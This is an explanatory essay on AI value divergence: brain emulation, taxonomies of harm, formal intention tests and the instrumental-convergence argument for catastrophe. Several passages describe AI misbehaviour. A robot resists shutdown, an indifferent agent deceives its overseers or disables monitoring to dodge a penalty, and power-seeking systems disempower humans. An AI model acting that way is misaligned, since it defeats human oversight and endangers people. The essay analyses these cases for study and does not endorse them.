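# Harm from AI Without Malice: Value Divergence in Human-Derived and Brain-Like Systems

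## Four ways an AI system can be derived from humans

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to hurt one another. An AI system can also do great harm without malice on anyone's part, because it pursues something other than what people want. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent both kinds of harm, has spent much of its effort on systems whose makers failed to give them the right aims.

One proposed remedy is to start from humans, since a program that copies a person's brain, or learns from what people have written, might have roughly human goals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efforts to reproduce brains in software, lists this hope among the motives for the work. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes a research agenda based on the premise that the brain holds lessons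 for building safe machines. The hope is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on what the engineers copy.

### Agents, training and values

An *AI agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal, with little human direction at each step. A chess program is a very narrow agent, while an assistant that books travel, spends money and sends e-mail on its own is much broader.

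Engineers *train* most of an agent's behaviour rather than writing it out by hand. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, score its outputs, and repeatedly nudge the numbers toward settings that would have scored better. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the score comes from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. The rule nearly always simplifies what the engineers want. If a cleaning robot earns points for dust collected, for example, it can earn more by emptying its bag on the carpet and collecting the same dust again. Mineault and colleagues treat this difficulty as part of *specification*, the task of getting AI systems to "do what we mean, not what we say".

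Here, a system's *values* are the goals that best explain its choices across many situations. A system can have values in this sense without having feelings or a moral sense. Its values are the tendencies it has after training, which can differ from the reward function used to train it. For example, suppose a game-playing agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent may learn to run right rather than to seek the coin, and nobody will notice the difference until someone moves the coin.

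There are three usual baselines for judging whether an AI system's values diverge: what the developer intended, what the user wishes, and what serves the interests of everyone affected. *Misalignment*, in the technical sense, is a departure from the developer's intent, while *value divergence* covers a departure from any of the three. A system can easily meet one baseline and fail another. Suppose a company sells an assistant meant to follow any lawful instruction, and a landlord has it search for every legal ground on which to evict his tenants. The assistant does what its developer intended and what its user wants, but the tenants lose their homes. An assistant that refuses to help with a fraud frustrates its user but serves nearly everyone else.

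### What each kind of system takes from people

*Whole brain emulation* aims to reproduce the structure of one person's brain in a program, closely enough that the program thinks and behaves as that person would.

*Brain-like AI* uses the brain's methods without copying any individual person. Engineers build a new system using the brain's architecture (how its parts connect and divide the labour) or its learning algorithms. One proposal that Mineault and colleagues review is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities that its learning works to reduce or increase. Today's artificial neural networks take their name from the brain, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the longer survey, describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from it.

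*Living neural tissue on chips* consists of neurons, some grown from human stem cells, on a grid of electrodes that stimulates them and reads their activity. Such cultures have learned to play a crude version of the video game Pong. The human neurons in them did not develop in a body and were not shaped by a childhood.

*Language models* are derived from recorded human behaviour. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. It usually then gets further training to make it a useful assistant. The model contains patterns learned from the writing, but no copy of any brain.

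| Kind of system | What it copies | What it leaves out | How far it had got by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | The structure and dynamics of one particular brain | Ideally nothing that affects behaviour; in practice much of the brain's chemistry and learning | Simplified models of worm and fly nervous systems; no human emulation |
| Brain-like AI | Architecture and learning methods | Any individual's memories and character; possibly the innate drives | Mostly proposals and partial models |
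| Living neural tissue on chips | Human nerve cells | Most of the brain's anatomy, the body, upbringing | Small laboratory cultures that learn simple tasks |
| Language models | Written records of what people say and do | The brain processes that produced the records | In wide everyday use, including as agents |

### How whole brain emulation would work

Emulation has the most developed plan of any route that copies the brain itself. Sandberg and Bostrom set it out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

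Their central distinction is between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. In their formal definition, a system has a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and it produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system, with its own state $X(t)$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, stays close to it, and gives the same outputs for the same inputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if $F = f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

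Brains almost certainly fail the strict version of this test. They probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

The work then falls into three stages.

1. **Scanning.** Technicians chemically fix a brain, slice it and image the slices. Workshop participants mostly thought that a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough, which is fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres.
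2. **Translation.** Software cleans up the images, traces each cell, finds the connections (synapses), identifies cell types and estimates how strongly each connection acts. The result is a database of the brain's parts, together with a mathematical model of how each part behaves.
3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the model from moment to moment, joined to a simulated body and probably a simulated environment, since a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to.

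Whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is a level, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, below which the details can be ignored, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. Most participants in an informal poll put that level somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells.

They also argue that the builders would not need to understand the brain as a whole. A complete parts list and the local rules of change would be enough, and the behaviour would emerge from them. Engineers could therefore copy a person's decency without a theory of decency, but they would not know where in the copy it was, and so would have no obvious way to check that it had been preserved.

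Emulation can also succeed to different degrees. On their scale, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity but does not reproduce a particular person. The next level is an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and only this kind has a specific person's character to preserve.

### The state of emulation in late 2026

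No organism's brain, not even a worm's, has been emulated well enough to settle these questions. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the problem into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running the model, and they find real but very uneven progress on all three since 2008.

Mapping has progressed furthest. A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which, and complete ones exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The cost per reconstructed neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The largest volume of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Researchers fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

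Recording brain activity lags behind imaging brain tissue, and probably will for a long time, because a microscope can scan dead tissue slowly, but activity must be captured as it happens. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while resolving single spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal). The closest attempts reach about 80% of a larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's neurons, at speeds that usually miss individual spikes. So modellers often know that two neurons connect without knowing what the connection does. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond.

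In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fruit fly brain from little more than a map of its connections. Every neuron in the model had identical properties. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that they set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even this crude model reproduced some simple responses.

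In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a virtual fly body. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the program turns events in the virtual world, such as contact with food or dust on the antennae, into currents in particular sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the network, and a handful of output neurons then steer the body, set its speed or extend its mouthparts. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. The company presented the result as a brain emulation with a body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the published code covered only the earlier brain model, not the new link to the body. The original scan covered only the brain, so the model lacked the real motor neurons. It also had no mechanism for changing its connections, so the fly cannot form long-term memories,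 according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*.

Researchers have since published better maps. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes a connectome, published in *Nature* in June, that joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps the same regions in a male fly, and its release prompted many online demonstrations in which "fly brains" played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The game-player had been overtrained on one music track and made little use of its visual input. In other projects, a flexible trained network produced most of the behavior.

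In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The combined model walked very much like a real fly, but it was biologically meaningless because worms have no legs. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model has copied whatever produces the behaviour in the animal.

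The gap is wider for mammals. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team assembled it from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse cortex rather than that of a particular mouse. Eon Systems has said that it plans to emulate a whole mouse brain, about 70 million neurons, within two years. That looks optimistic, since Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, thinks that just mapping a mouse brain would now take about five years and $100 million. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he expects the first human emulation within decades rather than a few years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

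*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. There are doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Even if it works, the model could turn out to be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because it learns to predict recordings.

### Which kind experts expect first

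Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, put a related question to 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025. They asked about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. Participants spread 100% of probability over what the first such mind would be:

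| First digital mind | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Machine learning system, such as a language model | 50% |
| None will ever exist | 20% |
| Brain simulation | 15% |
| Another kind, such as neuromorphic (brain-inspired) or quantum hardware | 10% |

(Medians need not add up to 100.) The order reverses when the question is which systems could have experiences in principle, with a median of 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine learning systems. Participants explained the difference mostly by noting that machine learning systems already exist and attract enormous investment, while large brain simulation projects have a record of missing their goals. Some added that advanced AI might speed up brain emulation, which would again put machine learning first.

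These numbers deserve only modest weight. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The survey was also about experience rather than values, and a system could pursue disastrous ends without feeling anything. Predicting which systems will arrive first is easier when the concern is harm, because language models already work as agents and human emulations do not.

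### Where the values might sit

Suppose an engineer wants to build a machine that is kind in the same way as a particular person. That person's kindness could lie in the brain wiring laid down by a lifetime of experience, or it could depend on innate drives, the built-in signals that make another person's pain unpleasant to watch. Most likely it needs both, and then a copy of the wiring without the chemistry of those signals might remember every kind act but have no inclination to repeat one. The problem is starker for brain-like AI, because its designers can copy the brain's learning method and choose the drives themselves. Nerve cells alone look like the least likely source of kindness, because kind and cruel people have much the same kinds of cells.

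Language models raise a different doubt, which Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate by imagining a model trained on one person's diary. It would imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but they expect it to fail in situations unlike anything in the diary, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one. Real language models learn from vastly more text, written by millions of people, so the analogy is loose. But a model might still reproduce what decent people write and lack whatever keeps those people decent when circumstances change.

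Human values may also not be good enough to be worth copying. Mineault and colleagues concede that people wage war and favour their own group, and that a naive replica of the brain would inherit these faults along with the virtues. A perfect copy of one person would have human values by definition, but could still diverge from the interests of everyone else. Whether deriving an AI system from humans makes it safe therefore depends on which of the things copied, if any, carries human values, and on whose values those would be.

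## Malice, indifference, recklessness and error told apart

People and AI systems can both do harm for different reasons. The reason matters because it determines what would have prevented the harm. A fine may stop someone who doesn't care about his victims but do little to deter someone who hates them, and better information prevents harm only if the person would have acted on it.

Suppose the manager of a chemical plant opens a valve and toxic waste flows into a river. The fish die, and people in the village downstream fall ill. The five versions of this story below differ only in the manager's aims and beliefs.

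### One poisoned river, five managers

*Malice* means wanting another's harm for its own sake. The malicious manager has hated the village since it voted against his plant, and he opens the valve to make the villagers sick. Their illness is his goal, so no harmless plan could give him what he wants.

*Instrumental harm* is harm chosen as a means to another end. The scheming manager wants land that belongs to a fish farm, but the owner won't sell, so the manager poisons the river to bankrupt the farm. He has nothing against the owner and would rather have bought the land, but his plan works only if the fish die.

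*Foreseen side-effect harm* is harm that the agent expects but seeks neither as a goal nor as a means. The indifferent manager opens the valve because proper disposal costs money. He knows what the waste will do to the village, but he gives that harm no weight for or against opening the valve. If the waste turned out to be harmless, he would be just as content.

A reckless manager knows of a serious risk and takes it without a good enough reason, though he isn't sure that harm will follow. He might, for example, postpone repairs to a tank that his engineers say may burst. Unlike the indifferent manager, he may care about the village a little.

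*Unforeseen side-effect harm* occurs when an action achieves its purpose but also does damage that the agent did not expect. The careless manager empties a tank that he thinks holds rinse water, without reading the data sheet that lists its contents. He is negligent because a reasonable manager would have read the sheet. If the chemical were new and no toxicologist had suspected it was harmful, the same harm would be an accident.

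*Plain error* is harm that results from failing to do what one was trying to do. The mistaken manager wants to send the waste to the treatment works, but he misreads a label and opens the wrong valve.

| Manager | What the harm was to him | Did he expect it? | What might have stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | His goal | Yes | Taking away his power to do it, or a heavy penalty |
| Scheming | A means to get the land | Yes | An easier way to get the land |
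| Indifferent | A by-product | Yes | A modest charge for dumping |
| Careless | A by-product | No | Reading the data sheet, if he cares about the village |
| Mistaken | The result of a failed attempt | No | A clearer label |

If the careless manager read the data sheet, he might be horrified, or he might shrug and open the valve anyway. Ignorance hides a person's values, so doing harm unknowingly is no evidence that those values are good.

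The malicious, scheming and indifferent managers all have values that diverge from the villagers' interests. The mistaken manager could care about the village as much as he should and still misread the label. An AI system with perfect values could make the same sort of mistake, because good values do not guarantee correct beliefs. Value divergence therefore includes malice but does not require it, and plain error is a separate problem.

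These labels also apply to each agent separately. If the manager hands the plant over to a control program and rewards it only for output, the program may predict that a discharge will contaminate the river and go ahead anyway, because nothing in its reward depends on the river. The harm is then a foreseen side effect for the program, but an unforeseen and probably negligent one for the manager, who never thought to check.

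### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether the difference between the scheming manager and the indifferent one matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the best-known answer to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker so long as he intends to save his own life rather than to kill. Under the modern doctrine, a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The standard example compares a bomber pilot who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first pilot acts wrongly and the second may be justified, even if they kill the same number of people.

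A traditional Catholic formulation sets four conditions:

1. The act itself must be good or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent must not will the bad effect, and must avoid it if he can get the good effect without it.
3. The bad effect must not be what produces the good effect.
4. The good effect must be valuable enough to compensate for the bad one.

The scheming manager fails the third condition because killing the fish is how he gets the land. The indifferent manager meets it, because he saves money by skipping disposal and would save just as much if the fish survived. But he fails the fourth, because a lower disposal bill does not compensate for a sick village. He also makes no attempt to limit the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is a common misreading of the doctrine to think a harm is excused merely because it was a side effect. A doctor cannot justify treating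 kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine by saying he only meant to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small.

A person can use harm as a means without bearing the victim any ill will. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives and regret the disability they cause. Instrumental harm can therefore be deliberate without being malicious. It is still intended, and First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* calls it "nonsense" to pretend that one does not intend a means one has chosen.

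It can be hard to distinguish a means from a side effect. The scheming manager could say that he intended only for the farm to lose its customers, and that the deaths of the fish were a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. This test works well here because the scheming manager's plan requires a fish farmer to ruin, while the indifferent manager's plan would work equally well if everyone in the village had already moved away.

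### What people mean by "intentionally"

People do not follow these distinctions closely in ordinary speech. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) describes an experiment on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company vice-president who tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

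The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, and in both the effect on the environment is a by-product he foresees. Yet 82% of readers of the harm story thought he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of readers of the help story thought he had helped it intentionally.

To check that the result wasn't specific to corporations, Knobe gave 42 more people a story about a lieutenant who orders his squad to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to the men. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he had done that intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise. People who assigned more blame or praise also tended to call the effect intentional, and Knobe suggested that the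 difference between blame and praise might explain why people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones.

The samples were small and came from one city's parks, and later researchers disagree about what causes the effect. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the literature, divides their explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. The philosopher Alfred Mele had argued that side effects are never intentional, but he withdrew the claim after seeing the finding in an early version of the original paper.

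It also creates a difficulty for the doctrine of double effect. Its defenders want to decide whether a harm was intended before they judge the act, and to base the judgment on the answer. If people call a harm intended partly because they already disapprove of the act, this reasoning is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many people would want to say that this person intended the workman's death, though they wouldn't say it of someone who diverted the trolley to save five lives.

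Most of Knobe's participants would presumably say that the indifferent manager poisoned the river intentionally. That may be a reasonable judgment of how much blame he deserves, but it doesn't distinguish him from the malicious manager, who calls for a different remedy. The claim that an AI system harmed people intentionally is ambiguous in the same way, so it is more useful to ask what would have changed the system's choice.

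### A definition that can apply to machines

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned that question into mathematics. Their idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would have lost its reason to act once the outcome no longer depended on the action. Write $a$ for the action the agent took, $a'$ for an alternative, $O$ for the outcome in question and $u$ for the agent's utility, a number that measures how good a result is by the agent's own lights. In simplified form, the agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if

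$E[u(a)] \le \max_{a'} E[u(a',\ O \leftarrow O_a)]$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its action $a$. The right side is the most it could expect from an alternative if $O$ were fixed at whatever value $a$ would have given it. When the inequality holds, fixing $O$ makes some alternative at least as good as $a$, so $a$ must have been worth choosing because of its effect on $O$.

In the poisoned river example, each manager gets a utility of 5 from dumping the waste and 0 from treating it, and the river will be poisoned whatever he does.

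- The indifferent manager still gets 5 for dumping, because that is the money he saves, and 0 for treating. He still prefers to dump, so he did not intend the poisoning.
- The scheming manager now gets the land even if he treats the waste, so treating is worth 5 as well. He intended the poisoning.
- The malicious manager gets his satisfaction either way, so treating is again worth 5, and he too intended it.

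A second test, in which the land is guaranteed instead of the poisoning, separates the scheming manager from the malicious one. The scheming manager would no longer have a reason to dump, but the malicious manager would carry on. The careless and mistaken managers did not intend the harm under any version of the test, because neither believed he was poisoning the river.

Intention depends on belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

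The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if they were all going to happen anyway, would remove the agent's reason to act. Using the smallest set keeps out irrelevant side effects.

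A different part of the framework covers negligence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame partly by how much an action raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with an alternative, and they let the judge replace the agent's own probabilities with those he ought to have had. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug in good faith because he was too lazy to read the warnings. He believed he was adding no risk, but someone who had read the warnings would have estimated that he was adding a great deal. The careless manager is in the same position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also reduce the blame when the safer alternative would have required a large sacrifice from the agent.

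Formalizing intention does not solve the problem of closeness. In one variant of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a side track, where a man's body will stop it and save five others. Whoever pulls the lever intends the man's death if the model uses a single variable for the collision and the death, but intends only the collision if it uses separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way, so people who disagree about the right model can still disagree about what an agent intends.

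Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition for AI systems. They pointed out that the earlier version could count an outcome as intended even though the agent had no influence over it. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward for viewing time. The algorithm does best if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this, so it makes little sense to say that the algorithm intended it. Under their definition, agents intend only outcomes they believe their decisions can affect.

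They also proved that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. For the indifferent manager, the path from the valve to the money he saves does not pass through the river. For a robot that fetches coffee, the path includes buying the beans, running the machine, and preventing anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. If the robot resists being switched off and succeeds in its errand, it intended to resist, even though nobody gave it that goal and it does not value staying on for its own sake.

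Ward and colleagues deliberately define intent as what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent want the outcome, at least as a means. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes side effects almost certain to follow. Someone who blows up an aeroplane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. By that broader standard, the indifferent manager did intend to poison the river, which is closer to what Knobe's participants thought about the chairman.

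### What a system needs in order to have intentions

These definitions require only that a system have some representation of what its actions cause, preferences among the results, and more than one available action. They don't require feelings, so a machine could be malicious without hatred if harming others was among its final goals.

It is often hard to tell what a trained network represents or prefers, so Ward and colleagues also offer a version of the test that uses only behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues apply this test to a game-playing agent that had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in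 many places did change course, which is evidence that they intended to get the coin.

The same method gave mixed results with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When he said an ambulance was already on its way, the model advised taking the aspirin. This fits the idea that it had intended to get him medical help.

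In a case that is harder to interpret, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the experimenter had changed more than the one outcome he meant to hold fixed. The test is weakest with language models because any change to the prompt can affect many things.

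A more basic objection is that machines have no intentions at all. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, has warned against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for AI systems, because they encourage people to imagine a human mind behind the output. The worry is reasonable, since a language model can write "I want to help" simply because that sentence is likely in the context, so it would be naive to take it as a report of a desire.

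Dennett (1981) gave the classic reply in *True Believers*, which distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. One can work from its physical make-up, or assume that it will do what it was built to do, as people do with an alarm clock. Or one can take what he called the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess computer does this when she reasons that it won't take her knight because it can see that it would lose a rook. Dennett claims that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system really does have beliefs, and there is no further fact to look for inside it.

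This is a permissive standard. Dennett applied the strategy even to thermostats, and under the behavioural test a thermostat would also count as intending to warm the room, since it shuts off the boiler if something else does the warming. Talk of beliefs adds nothing to a plain description of the thermostat's switch, but it adds a great deal with the chess computer, because nobody could predict the next move by following the electronics. It seems sensible to treat the attribution as more useful the more prediction it makes possible.

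Critics can still ask whether a useful description is also true. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss a later text in which Dennett described an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though talk of them is indispensable in practice. If that is right, neither machines nor people have intentions in the strict sense. The dispute matters a great deal for whether a machine can deserve blame, but much less for preventing harm, which requires knowing how the system will behave when circumstances change.

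### Putting a number on regard for others

Economists have a simple way of representing malice, indifference and concern on a single scale. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, assumed that people care about their own payoff plus some multiple of what others receive. In its simplest form, an agent gives each action the score

$S = g + w h$

where $g$ is the agent's own gain, $h$ is the effect on others, and $w$ is the weight that the agent puts on them. A positive weight makes the agent altruistic and a negative one makes it spiteful. With a weight of zero it is purely selfish, which is indifference in the sense used here.

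Levine tested the idea on laboratory bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish player should accept any positive amount, but many participants refused low offers, giving up money to punish the proposer. A fixed weight for each person could not explain the results, because players spiteful enough to refuse that often should also have demanded more as proposers than they did. Levine therefore also assumed that people put a lower weight on those they believe to be spiteful and a higher one on those they believe to be generous. He could then fit the data by supposing that 28% of players were altruistic, 52% mildly spiteful and 20% very spiteful. These shares come from small groups playing for small sums. Levine warns that the linear formula would be unsuitable for large stakes, but it still shows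 clearly how the attitudes differ.

In this example, an agent has three possible actions. Action A gives it a gain of 10 and does 100 units of harm to others. Action B gives it 9 and harms nobody. Action C gives it 2 and does 200 units of harm. The columns on the right show each action's score for three weights.

| Action | Own gain | Effect on others | Indifferent ($w = 0$) | Caring ($w = 0.1$) | Malicious ($w = -0.1$) |
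|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −100 | **10** | 0 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| C | 2 | −200 | 2 | −18 | **22** |

The indifferent agent chooses A and does 100 units of harm for one extra unit of gain. The caring agent chooses B. The malicious agent chooses C, giving up most of its possible gain to do as much harm as possible.

Now impose a penalty of 2 on both harmful actions.

| Action | Own gain after penalty | Indifferent | Caring | Malicious |
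|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | −2 | 18 |
| B | 9 | **9** | **9** | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −20 | **20** |

The indifferent agent switches to B and does no harm, while the malicious agent still chooses C. The malicious agent would prefer B only if the penalty were more than 13, compared with just over 1 for the indifferent agent. A little concern for others would also have prevented the harm, since an agent chooses B without a penalty if it gives others a weight above 0.01, a hundredth of the weight it gives itself.

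A single choice does not reveal what kind of agent made it. An agent with a weight of −0.05 is mildly malicious, but it chooses A, just as the indifferent agent does. They differ only when the penalty is added, because the indifferent agent then switches and the mildly malicious one does not. In some settings even a penalty would not distinguish them. Levine analysed a market experiment in which nine buyers bid for one object, and found that the buyers could behave identically whatever weight they put on others. A buyer who bid low only lost the object to someone else, so a spiteful buyer had no way to hurt anyone. An agent's good conduct when it cannot hurt anyone is therefore weak evidence about how it would act when it could.

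The scale measures only an agent's attitude. It does not show whether the harm in action A was a means or a by-product, and an indifferent agent will cause harm in either way if doing so serves its goals. The scale also excludes mistakes, because it applies only to agents that know what their actions will do.

In this example, a small penalty is enough to change the indifferent agent's choice, but only if the agent expects to receive it. If the chance of detection is below one half, the expected penalty is less than 1 and the agent goes back to A. It also goes back to A if it can disable the monitoring at a loss of 0.5, since A is then worth 9.5. An indifferent agent has no objection to deceiving its overseers or switching off their instruments, so its safety depends on whether they can prevent it from doing so.

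## The argument that indifference is enough for catastrophe

An agent that doesn't care what happens to other people may do them great harm for a small gain. Some AI safety researchers think a sufficiently capable AI system with the same indifference could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Their argument has five premises.

1. Very capable AI systems will choose actions for their outcomes, which means that they will have goals and plan how to reach them.
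2. Intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
4. Most final goals give a system reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from stopping it.
5. Such a system could prevail over human resistance.

If all five are true, a system that bears people no ill will could destroy or disempower them. It might use up the land and energy people need to live, as a side effect of its plans. It might also kill people because they could switch it off, which would be instrumental harm.

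### How the argument developed

The best-known summary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, who wrote in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The journalist Tom Chivers later took a book title from this line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, explains it as a warning that anyone who builds superhuman AI must be extremely careful about its values.

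In an earlier draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) focused on why people tend to picture AI wrongly. Humans predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because they have much the same emotions, but they also do it with minds that may have none of those emotions. He cites an experiment in which Barrett and Keil gave people stories about God, or nearly identical stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole earth. People who had firmly said that God can be everywhere at once still retold the stories as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Those who read about the computer also pictured it as too human, though less so. Yudkowsky gives natural selection as an example of great power without any attitude, friendly or hostile.

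Also in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it, not a feeling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two lines of thought in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, and his *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that agents with different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he added that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He inferred from these three ideas that humanity could easily become extinct, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk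 from competent non-aligned agents*, which reconstructs the argument and includes objections to it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes this argument more carefully. The systems he describes need only outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make plans using a model of the world, and accurately understand how gaining power would help those plans. He does not assume that one system would dominate the world or that capabilities would leap ahead suddenly. Unlike the short version, his argument also requires that developers have strong incentives to build such systems and that someone deploys ones with bad objectives, perhaps because they look good enough. He estimated the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised the figure to more than 10% in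 2022.

### Resentful humans and blind machines

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject two popular stories about how AI might turn deadly, even though both end in the outcome they fear.

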